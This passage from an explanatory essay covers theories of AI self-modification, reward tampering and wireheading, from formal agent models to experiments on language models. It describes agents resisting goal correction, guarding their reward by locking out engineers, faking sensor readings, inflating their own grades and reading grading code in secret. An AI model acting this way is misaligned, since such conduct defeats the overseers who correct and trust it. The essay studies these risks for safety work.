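In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent acts and receives an observation at each step. A *policy* is the rule that picks its action, given everything that has happened so far. Every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. (In a parallel version, it chooses its next policy directly.) A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, which exaggerates what real systems could do. The researchers also assumed that the scores and the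 agent's forecasts of its observations depend only on what the agent does and observes in the world, not on the modifications themselves.

The designer of such an agent must decide which utility function it uses to score the future and which policy it expects to follow later. Everitt and colleagues compared three combinations of these choices.

A *hedonistic agent* judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An *ignorant agent* judges the future by its present utility function, but its calculation assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever changes it makes to itself. A *present-goal agent*, which Everitt and colleagues call "realistic", also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that a modified version of itself would act differently. At step t, their value functions come to this:

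Hedonistic: E<sub>now</sub>[ Σ γ<sup>k</sup> × u<sub>t+k+1</sub>(h<sub>k</sub>) ]

Ignorant: E<sub>now</sub>[ Σ γ<sup>k</sup> × u<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>k</sub>) ]

Present-goal: E<sub>true</sub>[ Σ γ<sup>k</sup> × u<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>k</sub>) ]

The index k counts steps from the present, starting at 0, and h<sub>k</sub> is everything that has happened by the end of step t + k. The present utility function is u<sub>t</sub>, and u<sub>t+k+1</sub> is the one the agent will have by the end of that step. E<sub>now</sub> is the average over futures in which today's policy chooses every action. E<sub>true</sub> is the average over futures in which each action is chosen by the policy the agent will actually have by then.

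| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to choose its actions | Effect on self-modification | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present (the future policy gives the same result) | Encourages it | Caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | None either way | Damaging itself by accident |
| Present-goal | Present | Future | Discourages it | Resisting correction |

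Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each of them.

Theorem 14 concerns the hedonistic agent. Let u′ be a utility function that gives every possible history a score of 1. An agent that adopts u′ and keeps it will score 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No utility function in the model can give a step more than 1, so adopting and keeping u′ is optimal, whatever else the agent does. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how the change will affect its later behaviour, because u′ gives that behaviour a score of 1 too.

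According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in which self-modification they make. It forecasts its future actions using its present policy and scores them using its present utility function, so the modification doesn't affect the result. The agent might therefore change itself into something useless, much as a robot might damage its own circuits because it hadn't accounted for the harm.

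Theorem 16 is the formal counterpart of Omohundro's claim. If a present-goal agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good, by its original utility function, as the ones the first policy would have chosen. Suppose the agent is considering a successor policy that would choose badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above 0, so this flaw makes the successor's expected score lower than the original policy's. An optimal policy never takes a lower-scoring option, so the agent rejects the successor. The policy in charge at the next step is then also optimal by the original utility function, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

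The theorem allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the same choices faster, and it covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. Everitt and colleagues conceded that saying such an agent does well at its original goal is nearly tautological, since its value function measures exactly that. Bill Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues went further by showing that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties.

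Together, the theorems distinguish how well an agent foresees its future from which utility function it uses to judge that future. The ignorant agent and the present-goal agent both judge the future by their current utility function, and the ignorant agent would need only better foresight about itself to start protecting its goal. The hedonistic agent abandons its goal even with perfect foresight. So a claim that a sufficiently far-sighted AI would keep or drop its goal is incomplete unless we know which utility function the AI uses to judge what it foresees.

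### The chess program that can give itself full marks

Everitt and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. After each move, it receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either player has just won. Its initial utility function is the latest reward. Its designer hopes it will use its intelligence to find good moves, but it discovers a bug in the interface that lets it submit a command replacing its utility function with "return 1", which gives everything the maximum score.

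Some invented numbers show how each agent would see this. Suppose that honest play brings an average reward of 0.5 a turn, that careless play brings 0.1, and that γ = 0.9, so that a score of 1 at every turn adds up to 10. An agent whose utility function is "return 1" has no reason to prefer one move to another, so assume that it plays carelessly. Counting from the turn after the command:

| Agent | Value of playing on honestly | Value of switching to "return 1" |
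|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Present-goal | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command. The ignorant agent may or may not send it, since it wrongly expects to keep playing well either way. The present-goal agent does not send the command, because it foresees that its successor would play badly and be content. It could still gain by altering the chess program to reward lost games, because its utility function counts rewards. The theorem does not rule this out, since it covers only changes to the utility function.

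The hedonistic agent's behavior after the switch is less clear. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its deluded rewards, and could be hard to stop. They call this a *survival agent*, meaning an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code running unchanged, and give computer viruses as a very simple example. In a more benign case, the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They did not work out which conditions lead to each case.

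Every history in their model goes on forever and nothing in it represents being off, so the model can't settle this without an addition. Shutdown isn't the better choice whether the steps after it count as 1 or 0. If "return 1" also gives 1 to each of those steps, all outcomes tie, as they did for the agent that thought nothing mattered. If those steps count as 0, the agent can lose up to 10 by being off.

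The present-goal agent will resist if its engineers gave it the wrong goal and try to correct it, because the same calculation that leads it to reject "return 1" leads it to reject the correction. Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent already knows which of its actions would modify it, and how. A trained system would have to learn this, possibly by making some of the modifications it would have wanted to avoid.

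### Whose standpoint counts

Philosophers argued about the standpoint question long before anyone raised it for machines. They asked what a person has reason to do now about desires they will have only later.

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that reasons we will have in the future can give us reasons now. If someone will be in Italy in six weeks and will have a reason to speak Italian then, they have a reason to start learning it now, even if they feel no desire to. Nagel thought that anyone who denied this failed to see the present as one time among others that are equally real. This seems to favour the hedonistic agent, which lets its later selves judge their own moments. But Nagel also considered a person who values spontaneity and risk and expects to value security and status in twenty years. He allowed that this person might treat the later values as a source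 of reasons, or might judge them worthless and give them no weight. A chess agent could likewise give no weight to the satisfaction of its "return 1" successor if it regarded that satisfaction as worthless.

Derek Parfit set out the opposing view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the *present-aim theory*, a person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve their present aims. The simplest version takes those aims as they are, while others count only aims that would survive clear and informed thought, or exclude some aims as irrational. Parfit used the theory against the view that each person should care equally about every part of their own life. Under that view, people may favour themselves over others, but their reasons can't depend on when they are acting. Parfit asked what could justify treating "I" and "now" differently.

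One of his examples is close to Omohundro's. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in a few years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He protects his present goal from his later self because he can foresee how that self might differ.

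Parfit also imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because by intelligence he meant only skill at predicting and planning, and the man could still excel at both. Similarly, even if Nagel is right that a present-goal agent should not ignore reasons it will have later, the agent will still choose whatever its value function ranks highest.

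A more recent proposal divides the authority between a person's selves. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. As he explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, his present values might favor remaining child-free, while his future values as a parent might favor adopting. He suggested that a person in this position should think of themselves as a group of selves with different values. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), his book, argues that the group should decide using the person's current beliefs about what is likely and a weighted average of the utility functions of their past, present and future selves.

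For the chess agent, averaging over selves gives a result between the hedonistic agent's and the present-goal agent's. Suppose we ignore past selves and give the future self a weight of f and the present self a weight of 1 − f. Both selves value honest play at 5. The present self values the switch at 1 and the future self values it at 10, so its average value is (1 − f) × 1 + f × 10 = 1 + 9f, which exceeds 5 when f is above 4/9. The agent makes the same choice as the present-goal agent when f is 0 and the same choice as the hedonistic agent when f is 1.

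The future self's score of 10 is somewhat suspect, though. A utility function that returns 1 for everything expresses no preferences, just like one that returns 0 for everything. The switch looks attractive only if a score of 1 from one utility function is worth as much as a score of 1 from another, which expected utility theory doesn't guarantee. The same objection applies to the hedonistic agent. Theorem 14 shows what an agent would do if its designers, perhaps without noticing, built it to treat equal scores from different utility functions as equally valuable.

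The dispute affects what a machine would do if it predicted that it would lose interest in its goal. Suppose the controller predicts that a memory fault after day five will leave it wanting only to be off. If it is a present-goal agent, it counts this as a loss of five days' work, or 3 tanks, and will repair the fault today if the repair means losing fewer than 3 tanks. A hedonistic agent would count the shutdown as a success, since by then it will want to be off. But even the hedonistic agent has no reason to stop on day one, just as the agent whose last categorical desire lapses in year 300 has no reason to stop in year 5.

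### When ending itself serves the goal

The survival argument assumes that if the agent stopped, nothing else would advance its goal equally well, which is sometimes false. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the more capable one can take control.

Suppose a newer controller could clean a tank with probability 0.9 each day, but the plant has power for only one controller. If the old controller hands over on the first morning, it expects 10 × 0.9 = 9 clean tanks instead of 6, so it switches itself off. But if the new controller shares its goal only with probability p, and otherwise cleans nothing, handing over yields an expected 9p clean tanks, which is better than staying on only when p is above two thirds. Omohundro similarly argued that an agent that has made copies of itself loses less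 when one of them is lost, but that each copy will usually still try to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

An agent's own existence can also get in the way of its goal, as with the wiki's example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. The same would be true of the controller if its pump leaked oil that fouled, on average, 0.7 of a tank each day. Each day of work would then leave the plant 0.1 of a tank worse off, and if the controller couldn't fix the leak or run without the pump, it would do best to stop at once. A controller that failed to predict the leak would carry on. In this case, better foresight does lead an agent with a goal to shut itself down, because it still has that goal.

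### When changing the goal pays

The argument for goal preservation has exceptions. Omohundro described a contrived utility function that counts how long the utility function stored inside the agent is set to zero. An agent with this function does best by replacing it with one that is always zero. He also thought an agent might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use, if storing them used a lot of resources. Bostrom added that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion.

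An agent has more realistic reasons to change its goals when it has to deal with other agents. Omohundro suggested that a defeated military system would rather accept a modification that keeps some of its original goals than let the victors destroy it completely. The system can't both survive and keep all its goals, so it would give up some of them so that something remains to pursue the rest.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines such cases in detail. It opens with a story about an AI that wants only paperclips, whose frightened programmers may turn it off. The AI considers promising to look after their welfare, but realises that its future self would break the promise once the danger had passed, and that the programmers probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires.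 As with the threatened AI in Häggström's example, the change serves the old goal, because an AI that half cares about paperclips will make more of them than one that is off.

Miller and colleagues argued that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could sometimes produce more of them by changing that goal. Other agents can see at least something of the AI's utility function and treat it differently depending on what they see, so adopting a new pattern of behaviour while keeping the old goal may not produce as many paperclips. Theorem 16 excludes such cases by assuming that the agent's observations don't depend on its modifications. That assumption fails when others can inspect an agent's goal and respond to it.

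Miller and colleagues also found uses for a visible change of goal in bargaining and blackmail. In one example, two agents must divide $100 and will get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that has made itself hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent has done the same. In another, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to harm it, so it publicly gives itself an intense aversion to green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

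A series of such changes can also defeat the agent's original goal. Miller and colleagues imagined a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that become allies, each adopting a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their mixed utility function, the extra thumbtacks from cooperation outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip maximiser approved each change by the goal it had at the time, and it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by including in its first change a rule against any later change that its original goal would reject. But the thumbtack maximiser would then have trusted it less as an ally, knowing that the old goal could still block later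 changes.

An AI that has changed its goal may consider destroying itself to protect the new one. Later in the opening story, the former paperclip maximiser, which now cares about humanity, worries that its earlier self may have hidden a switch that will restore the old goal and then erased the memory of doing so. It searches for the switch and briefly considers self-destruction, but decides that the danger is too small. Its reasoning amounts to comparing r × B with (1 − r) × G, where r is the chance of reverting, B is the harm it would do if it reverted, and G is the good it will do if it doesn't, both measured from a baseline in which it no longer exists. If B were a hundred times as large as G, a 1% chance of reverting would make self-destruction the better choice.

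## The case that an agent would take over its own reward

An agent that wants reward can abandon its task without changing its goal, because controlling the measurement may bring more reward than doing the work. The water-plant controller, for example, expects a reward of 6 from honest work and 10 from altering its sensor. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the computer scientists Ring and Orseau examined four kinds of agent and found that all but the one that wants knowledge would regularly do something similar.

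### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau based their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns a probability to every computable world that fits its experience so far and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers can use it to study what an agent would do with unlimited memory and computing time.

They divided the agent's surroundings into two parts. The inner environment contains the actual task. The *delusion box* sits between the inner environment and the agent's senses, and can change what the agent observes. Each step goes like this:

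1. The agent chooses an action for the inner environment and a program for the box.
2. The inner environment produces an observation.
3. The box runs the program on that observation.
4. The agent receives the program's output.

At first, the program passes on every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs any observations the agent chooses. A picture taped over a camera lens is a simple delusion box, and so is the controller's altered sensor.

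The *reward-seeking agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and tries to maximize its total reward over a fixed number of future steps. It programs the box to replace the reward with 1. It can leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so it still sees its surroundings.

The *goal-seeking agent* scores 1, only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that score. Suppose the agent needs ten actions to reach the goal honestly, but the box could fake success with three observations. Honest success is then worth 2<sup>−10</sup> and faked success 2<sup>−3</sup>, so the agent does better with the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2<sup>−7</sup>, which is less than 1%. The agent has a goal in the ordinary sense, but its utility function takes only observations as input, so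 it scores faked success the same as real success.

The *prediction-seeking agent* scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It will make mistakes in a complicated environment, so it programs the box to output something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros. Unlike the surprise-avoiding agent discussed earlier, it doesn't have to find a dark room, because it can make its observations predictable wherever it is.

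The *knowledge-seeking agent* aims to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some distant time. Its score is minus the share of worlds that remain. Suppose it starts with eight equally likely worlds, all of which contain a delusion box. If it sets the box to output a 1, all eight worlds predict a 1, so it learns nothing and scores −1. Without the box, three observations might rule out four worlds, then two, then one, leaving a single world and a score of −1/8. Ring and Orseau made this argument for an idealised version of this agent that chooses its actions with full knowledge of its environment, and expected a learning version to behave similarly.

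"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, because it would avoid the delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own observations. But this solution seems to have a serious drawback. A knowledge-seeking controller would value clean tanks only as a source of information, and it might flood the plant if it could learn more that way.

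### How sure the agent has to be

An agent that tries to use a delusion box that doesn't exist wastes its effort, so the reward-seeking agent needs some confidence before it switches. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Ring and Orseau compared the two options:

Use the box: worth more than P × 1

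Leave it alone: worth less than P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The agent will use the box once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r). Moving the terms in P to one side gives P(2 − r) > 1, and so

P > 1/(2 − r)

For the controller, r is 0.6 and the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. An agent that earned nothing from honest work would switch at 0.5, and one that earned 0.95 a step would switch at about 0.95.

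These figures are the latest points at which the agent would switch, because the calculation assumes that honest work earns the full reward of 1 at every step if there is no box. If honest work instead earns 0.6 whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing, the agent switches when P passes 0.6.

Giving the agent more reward for honest work therefore delays the switch but doesn't prevent it if the box is real, because the agent can explore its environment to bring P as close to 1 as it needs. Better foresight also pushes a reward-seeking agent toward the switch, since it makes the agent more certain of what the box would do.

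Africa and Ting's result that tampering beats doing the task holds however heavily the agent discounts the future. But it assumes that tampering is always available and always gives the maximum reward of 1. In practice, an attempt to alter a sensor can fail, take a long time or attract attention.

So far, the agent's goal has been reward because its designers chose that goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, considered an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards it receives. Its designers send a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that was. It may conclude that the sending of the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. At the water plant, every reward for a clean tank has also been a signal on a wire. If the controller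 interferes with the wire once and receives a 1 for a dirty tank, the result is evidence that its goal is the signal rather than clean tanks.

### What the agent does afterwards

Ring and Orseau noted that their wireheaded reward-seeking agent, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and take in information about the world. It also still has its original goal, so after seizing its reward today it wants to receive it tomorrow as well. A hedonistic agent that has rewritten its utility function, by contrast, may no longer prefer anything to anything else.

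In the first version of Ring and Orseau's model, the agent cannot die and has nothing to lose by using the box. They then placed the agent's code inside the environment, where something else could overwrite it, and compared the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original.

They worked through a simple case in which the agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton" program, which takes the same action every time and makes the box output a reward of 0. While the original code is running, it has the box output a reward of 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its code is intact and 0 if it isn't, which is how the survival agent scores its future. Because the two agents score every future the same way, the best strategy for getting reward in this case is also the best strategy for staying alive.

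Ring and Orseau called this an argument rather than a proof, and suggested that it holds more widely. The argument depends on what happens to the reward after the agent is gone. If the box kept producing 1s after something overwrote the agent, and the agent's utility function counted those 1s, the agent would have no reason to protect itself.

The controller example shows how strong the motive can be when the reward does stop. Suppose the controller alters the sensor on the first morning, and each night there is a one-in-ten chance that an engineer notices and cuts the power for good. Its expected reward over the ten days is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹, or about 6.5, slightly more than the 6 it could get without altering the sensor. If the nightly chance were above about 12%, it would expect more reward from leaving the sensor alone.

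But the controller with the altered sensor can also lock the power cabinet. The controller that counted clean tanks spent a day fitting the lock and lost 0.6 of a tank by doing so. This one loses nothing, because the altered sensor gives a reward of 1 however the controller spends its time. With the lock fitted, it can again expect a reward of 10. An agent that has taken over its reward has no other work to do, so it can use all its abilities to guard that reward.

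The agent may also never have reason to stop guarding its reward. An agent that faces a one-in-1,000 chance of losing its reward each day can expect about 1,000 days of it, and halving the risk doubles that to 2,000. Discounting shrinks these gains but doesn't eliminate them. An agent with no competing use for its resources will keep reducing the risk as long as it can, including the risk from people who might reclaim the reward channel. In an article for the AI news site The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

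An agent that takes over its own reward may also end up more like the slumped addict. Tomasik (2014) argued that simple learners that stumble on a way to fake their reward would "just get stuck and accomplish little of importance", like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb forever. A learner without boredom or diminishing returns may keep exploiting one source of reward until it wears itself out. The rats with electrodes in their brains did roughly this when they neglected to eat, even though food would have let them keep pressing the button for longer.

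The robot and the rats don't plan to protect their future rewards. An agent may fail to do this because it can't foresee the threat or doesn't value the future enough. Suppose that altering the sensor takes the controller a full day, during which it earns nothing. If it cares only about today's reward, it expects 0.6 from working and 0 from tampering, so it keeps cleaning tanks. If it counts all ten days, it expects 6 from working and 9 from tampering, so it tampers. Cohen and colleagues discuss caring only about near-term reward, or *myopia*, as one remedy, though they have concerns about all the remedies they cover.

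The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are a harder case because using the delusion box replaces their real observations with invented ones, so they can't see danger coming. Ring and Orseau suggested that the goal-seeking agent might first seek safety, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and only then use the box. The prediction-seeking agent has a worse dilemma, because it needs information about its surroundings to survive, but collecting that information leads to prediction errors.

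An agent that gets stuck may well end up switched off, but it won't have chosen that because it foresaw its own satisfaction.

### Goals that refer to the world

Bill Hibbard thought the delusion box showed that the agents had the wrong kind of utility function. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he gave his dogs as an example. He couldn't see or hear them, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs and judged how they were from his mental model of the house rather than his current observations, so he would avoid any delusion that made the model less accurate.

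In Hibbard's remedy, the agent uses its past actions and observations to build a model of its environment, then calculates utility from the state of the world as the model represents it. Hibbard tested this on a toy environment with three true-or-false variables. The agent can observe two of them directly, and it scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that a random disturbance has a 1% chance of changing one of them at each step. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite its own observations.

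Hibbard proved that the agent would not use the box. If it leaves its observations unaltered, it can guess the third variable every time, because the value is always one it observed a step earlier. If it overwrites them, it has to rely on the pattern. After 50 steps there is only about a 60% chance that no disturbance has occurred, and the accuracy of its guesses is approaching that of coin tosses. Faked observations can't help, because the agent knows it faked them and they carry no information about the third variable.

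He acknowledged that he had shown this only with examples and had not proved it for a broad class of agents. His method also requires designers to describe what they care about before the agent has built its model, and to hope that the description will match something in the model. For example, "clean tank" has to refer to tanks that are actually clean, not tanks that look clean to the camera.

Hibbard pointed out that an agent in a completely predictable world would no longer need to observe it once its model was accurate. A tank-cleaning controller with perfect foresight would therefore lose nothing by using a box that replaced its observations with fakes, since it would already know the state of every tank. It would also gain nothing, because its score depends on the tanks in its model, and it would keep cleaning them with or without the box.

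*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. It can change the *reward function*, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or it can feed that program false information. The paper illustrates the first with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The agent's designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two squares on the grid also change how much reward the agent gets for rocks and for diamonds.

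An agent that simply maximises the reward it will receive changes the settings so that both pay, and then collects both. The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to a 2007 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent score every imagined future with the reward function it has at the moment. Changing the settings then gains it nothing, because the function doing the scoring is still the old one. What the agent does about the user depends on whether it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour:

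| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rocks and diamonds to pay | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and foresees that a change would alter its behaviour | Avoids the user and the settings | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores the effect of a change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings | Diamonds |
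| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

The second agent in the table, the present-goal agent, protects a mistaken goal from correction. The third agent plans as the ignorant agent did in the earlier comparison, without accounting for the effects of self-modification. That looked like a defect earlier, but here it means the agent doesn't resist correction.

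None of this stops an agent from feeding its reward function false information. In a second version of the grid, the agent can see only four squares and can add imaginary diamonds to its view, like little pictures taped to a camera lens. It fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area, where the unchanged reward function rewards it as if the diamonds were real. Ring and Orseau had also noted that Schmidhuber's design would not prevent an agent from using the delusion box.

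To address this problem, Everitt and colleagues used Hibbard's idea of calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that knows it taped up the pictures doesn't believe the diamonds are there, so it gets no reward for them. But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent represents 90% confidence that a tank is clean as the pair (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order of the two numbers, the same reward function will treat that belief as 90% confidence that the tank is dirty. Everitt and colleagues also left open how to specify a good reward function.

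Tomasik made much the same distinction as the one between hedonistic and present-goal agents. He expected an agent to wirehead if it judges the action by the utility function it will have afterwards, and to refuse if it judges the action by the one it has beforehand.

He made the same point about people. Someone's utility might be their own happiness plus half the happiness of each of their two children. If everyone in the family has a happiness of 8, the parent's utility is 16. Entering a machine that gives a lifelong illusion of a perfect life would raise the parent's happiness to 10, but the neglected children's happiness would fall to 2 each. The parent's utility would then be 12, so the parent stays out. Once inside, the parent would believe that the children were happy too, but the parent makes the decision before entering.

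Tomasik expected most AIs to avoid wireheading, because simple ones wouldn't know how to do it and sophisticated ones would see that it defeated their goals. He called the argument speculative and said he had heard of AIs that had wireheaded. The argument assumes that a sophisticated AI will have goals about the world. It doesn't cover a highly capable agent that wants the reward signal itself, since that agent would know how to tamper with the signal and wouldn't defeat any goal by doing so.

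*Superintelligence and wireheading*, a forum post, describes how the problem could return even in an agent built to care about the world. Suppose one part of the agent rates the options and another part picks the one with the highest rating. If the second part became much more capable, it might start choosing actions that corrupt the rating part to get higher ratings in future. A commenter asked why anyone would have trained the choosing part to care about future ratings when its job was to pick the best option now. This objection seems right for this particular design, but it makes the answer depend on what training has actually produced rather than on how an agent ought to work.

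### What training with reward produces

Engineers don't write a goal into a neural network when they train it with reward. Since 2022, alignment researchers have argued over whether to expect a network trained this way to learn to pursue reward.

In *policy-gradient* training, which is common for language models, the reward is used only to adjust the network, so that actions that preceded an unusually high reward become more likely. The network need not represent the reward at all, unlike Cohen and colleagues' agent, which uses its rewards to form hypotheses about its goal.

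Suppose engineers train a controller like this by rewarding it for clean tanks. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, such as recognising cloudy water and opening the right valve. Later, the controller becomes clever enough to realise that it could take control of the reward. Doing this once would make it more likely to do it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it has come to care about clean tanks, it will foresee that rewarding itself for tampering would soon turn it into something that doesn't clean them. It therefore has the same reason to leave the reward alone that Omohundro's agents have to protect their goals.

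One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should favour a network that aims at reward over one that aims at the task. Suppose that in 5% of training episodes, the sensor is wrong and gives reward only for a tank that looks clean but isn't. A network that always cleans the tank properly gets an average reward of 0.95, while one that does whatever is rewarded gets 1, so training favours the second. If the sensor were always right, both would get 1 and training would favour neither.

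Defenders of the sceptical view reply that selecting agents for something doesn't guarantee that they will want it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people still use contraception. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever regularly comes with it, such as clean tanks when an agent is rewarded for cleaning them. Whether a network ends up pursuing reward or one of these other things may depend on what it could represent early in training, when its habits were forming.

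The sceptical argument is weaker for language models because of this last point. A robot that starts training with no concepts will probably learn about tanks long before it learns about reward. A language model has read a great deal about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before its first rewarded episode. If it sometimes thinks about what a grader will reward, and doing so leads to a higher grade, training can reinforce that thinking. Taking the arguments together, I think wireheading could result from training, but neither the use of reward nor greater intelligence makes it inevitable.

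### Experiments on language models

Africa and Ting tested what happens when a language model controls its own reward. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to say whether a film review was positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three arrangements:

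- *Control*: an outside measure of accuracy determined the reward.
- *Honest*: the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- *Selfgrade*: the model's grade for its own answer was the reward.

The clearest results came from Llama's summaries. With outside grading, Llama's reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. When its own grades set the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 and accuracy fell to about 0.05. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation by subtracting accuracy from the average grade. For summaries, inflation was about 0.55 in the Honest arrangement, where inflated grades earned the models nothing, and about 0.92 in the Selfgrade arrangement. The models were already overconfident, and control of the reward added 0.37 to the inflation.

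Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suspected that a guaranteed high grade becomes more attractive when a task is ambiguous, because a model can't count on being right. Mistral got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do its task.

This is wireheading in the sense of controlling the measurement, but it is weak evidence that either model wanted reward. When a model happened to write a high grade, that grade was its reward, so training made high grades more common. This would happen even if the model didn't know it was in training and didn't forecast its future reward. I would call the result a learned habit. Africa and Ting found that the models exploited their grades only when the set-up rewarded them for it, but warned that more capable models might inflate grades for other reasons,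 such as influencing whether people deploy them.

Another experiment came closer to deliberate interference. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a new environment, in fewer than 1% of attempts, although nobody had trained them to do that. Neither retraining the models not to exploit their tasks nor training them to be harmless removed the behaviour completely.

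The low rate is evidence against these models having become committed reward-seekers, since an agent that wanted reward above all else would rewrite its reward function at almost every safe opportunity. But the rare cases show that models that learn to exploit small flaws can go on to tamper with the reward itself. According to the review, the training sequence was also artificial and may have no counterpart in ordinary training.

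More recent models often try to find out how they will be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training looked for or read the grading program in up to a third of samples on tests designed to detect reward-seeking. The paper also cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In its intermediate submissions, Sol hid code that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

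A model that reads its grading program might be pursuing the reward, or it might have learned that reading the program is a good way to complete a badly described task. The forum post *confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that developers might produce more cheating just by training a model to be eager to please, even in conversations that gave it no chance to cheat. So a model's cheating at chess isn't enough to show that a faulty reward taught it to cheat.

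*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes research by Anthropic in which a model's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was affecting what the model did. This is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than the inflated grades, but a model could also use this representation to pass a test without caring about its score. To tell whether it cares about the score, researchers would have to have the model choose between high reward for an unfinished task and no reward for a finished one, across many kinds of work.

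## The case that an agent would be satisfied and stop striving

An agent that has seized its reward keeps guarding it because each further day adds to its total. If the total stopped growing, the agent would have nothing more to gain and might stop striving on its own. Whether it would also shut itself down depends on how its designers define "enough" reward.

### What counts as enough

A *bounded* utility function has an upper limit, but the agent may approach that limit forever without reaching it. Suppose the water-plant controller scores n/(n + 1) for n clean tanks. Each tank raises the score by less than the one before, but the score never reaches 1, so the controller's reason to continue weakens without ever disappearing.

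A *capped* utility function reaches its limit. If a controller's utility is the number of clean tanks, up to three, then three clean tanks give it the maximum and a fourth adds nothing.

A *homeostatic* goal penalises excess as well as shortage, much as a body suffers from being too hot or too cold. If the controller loses a point for every clean tank above or below three, a fourth clean tank lowers its score.

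| Clean tanks | No limit | Bounded | Capped at three | Homeostatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
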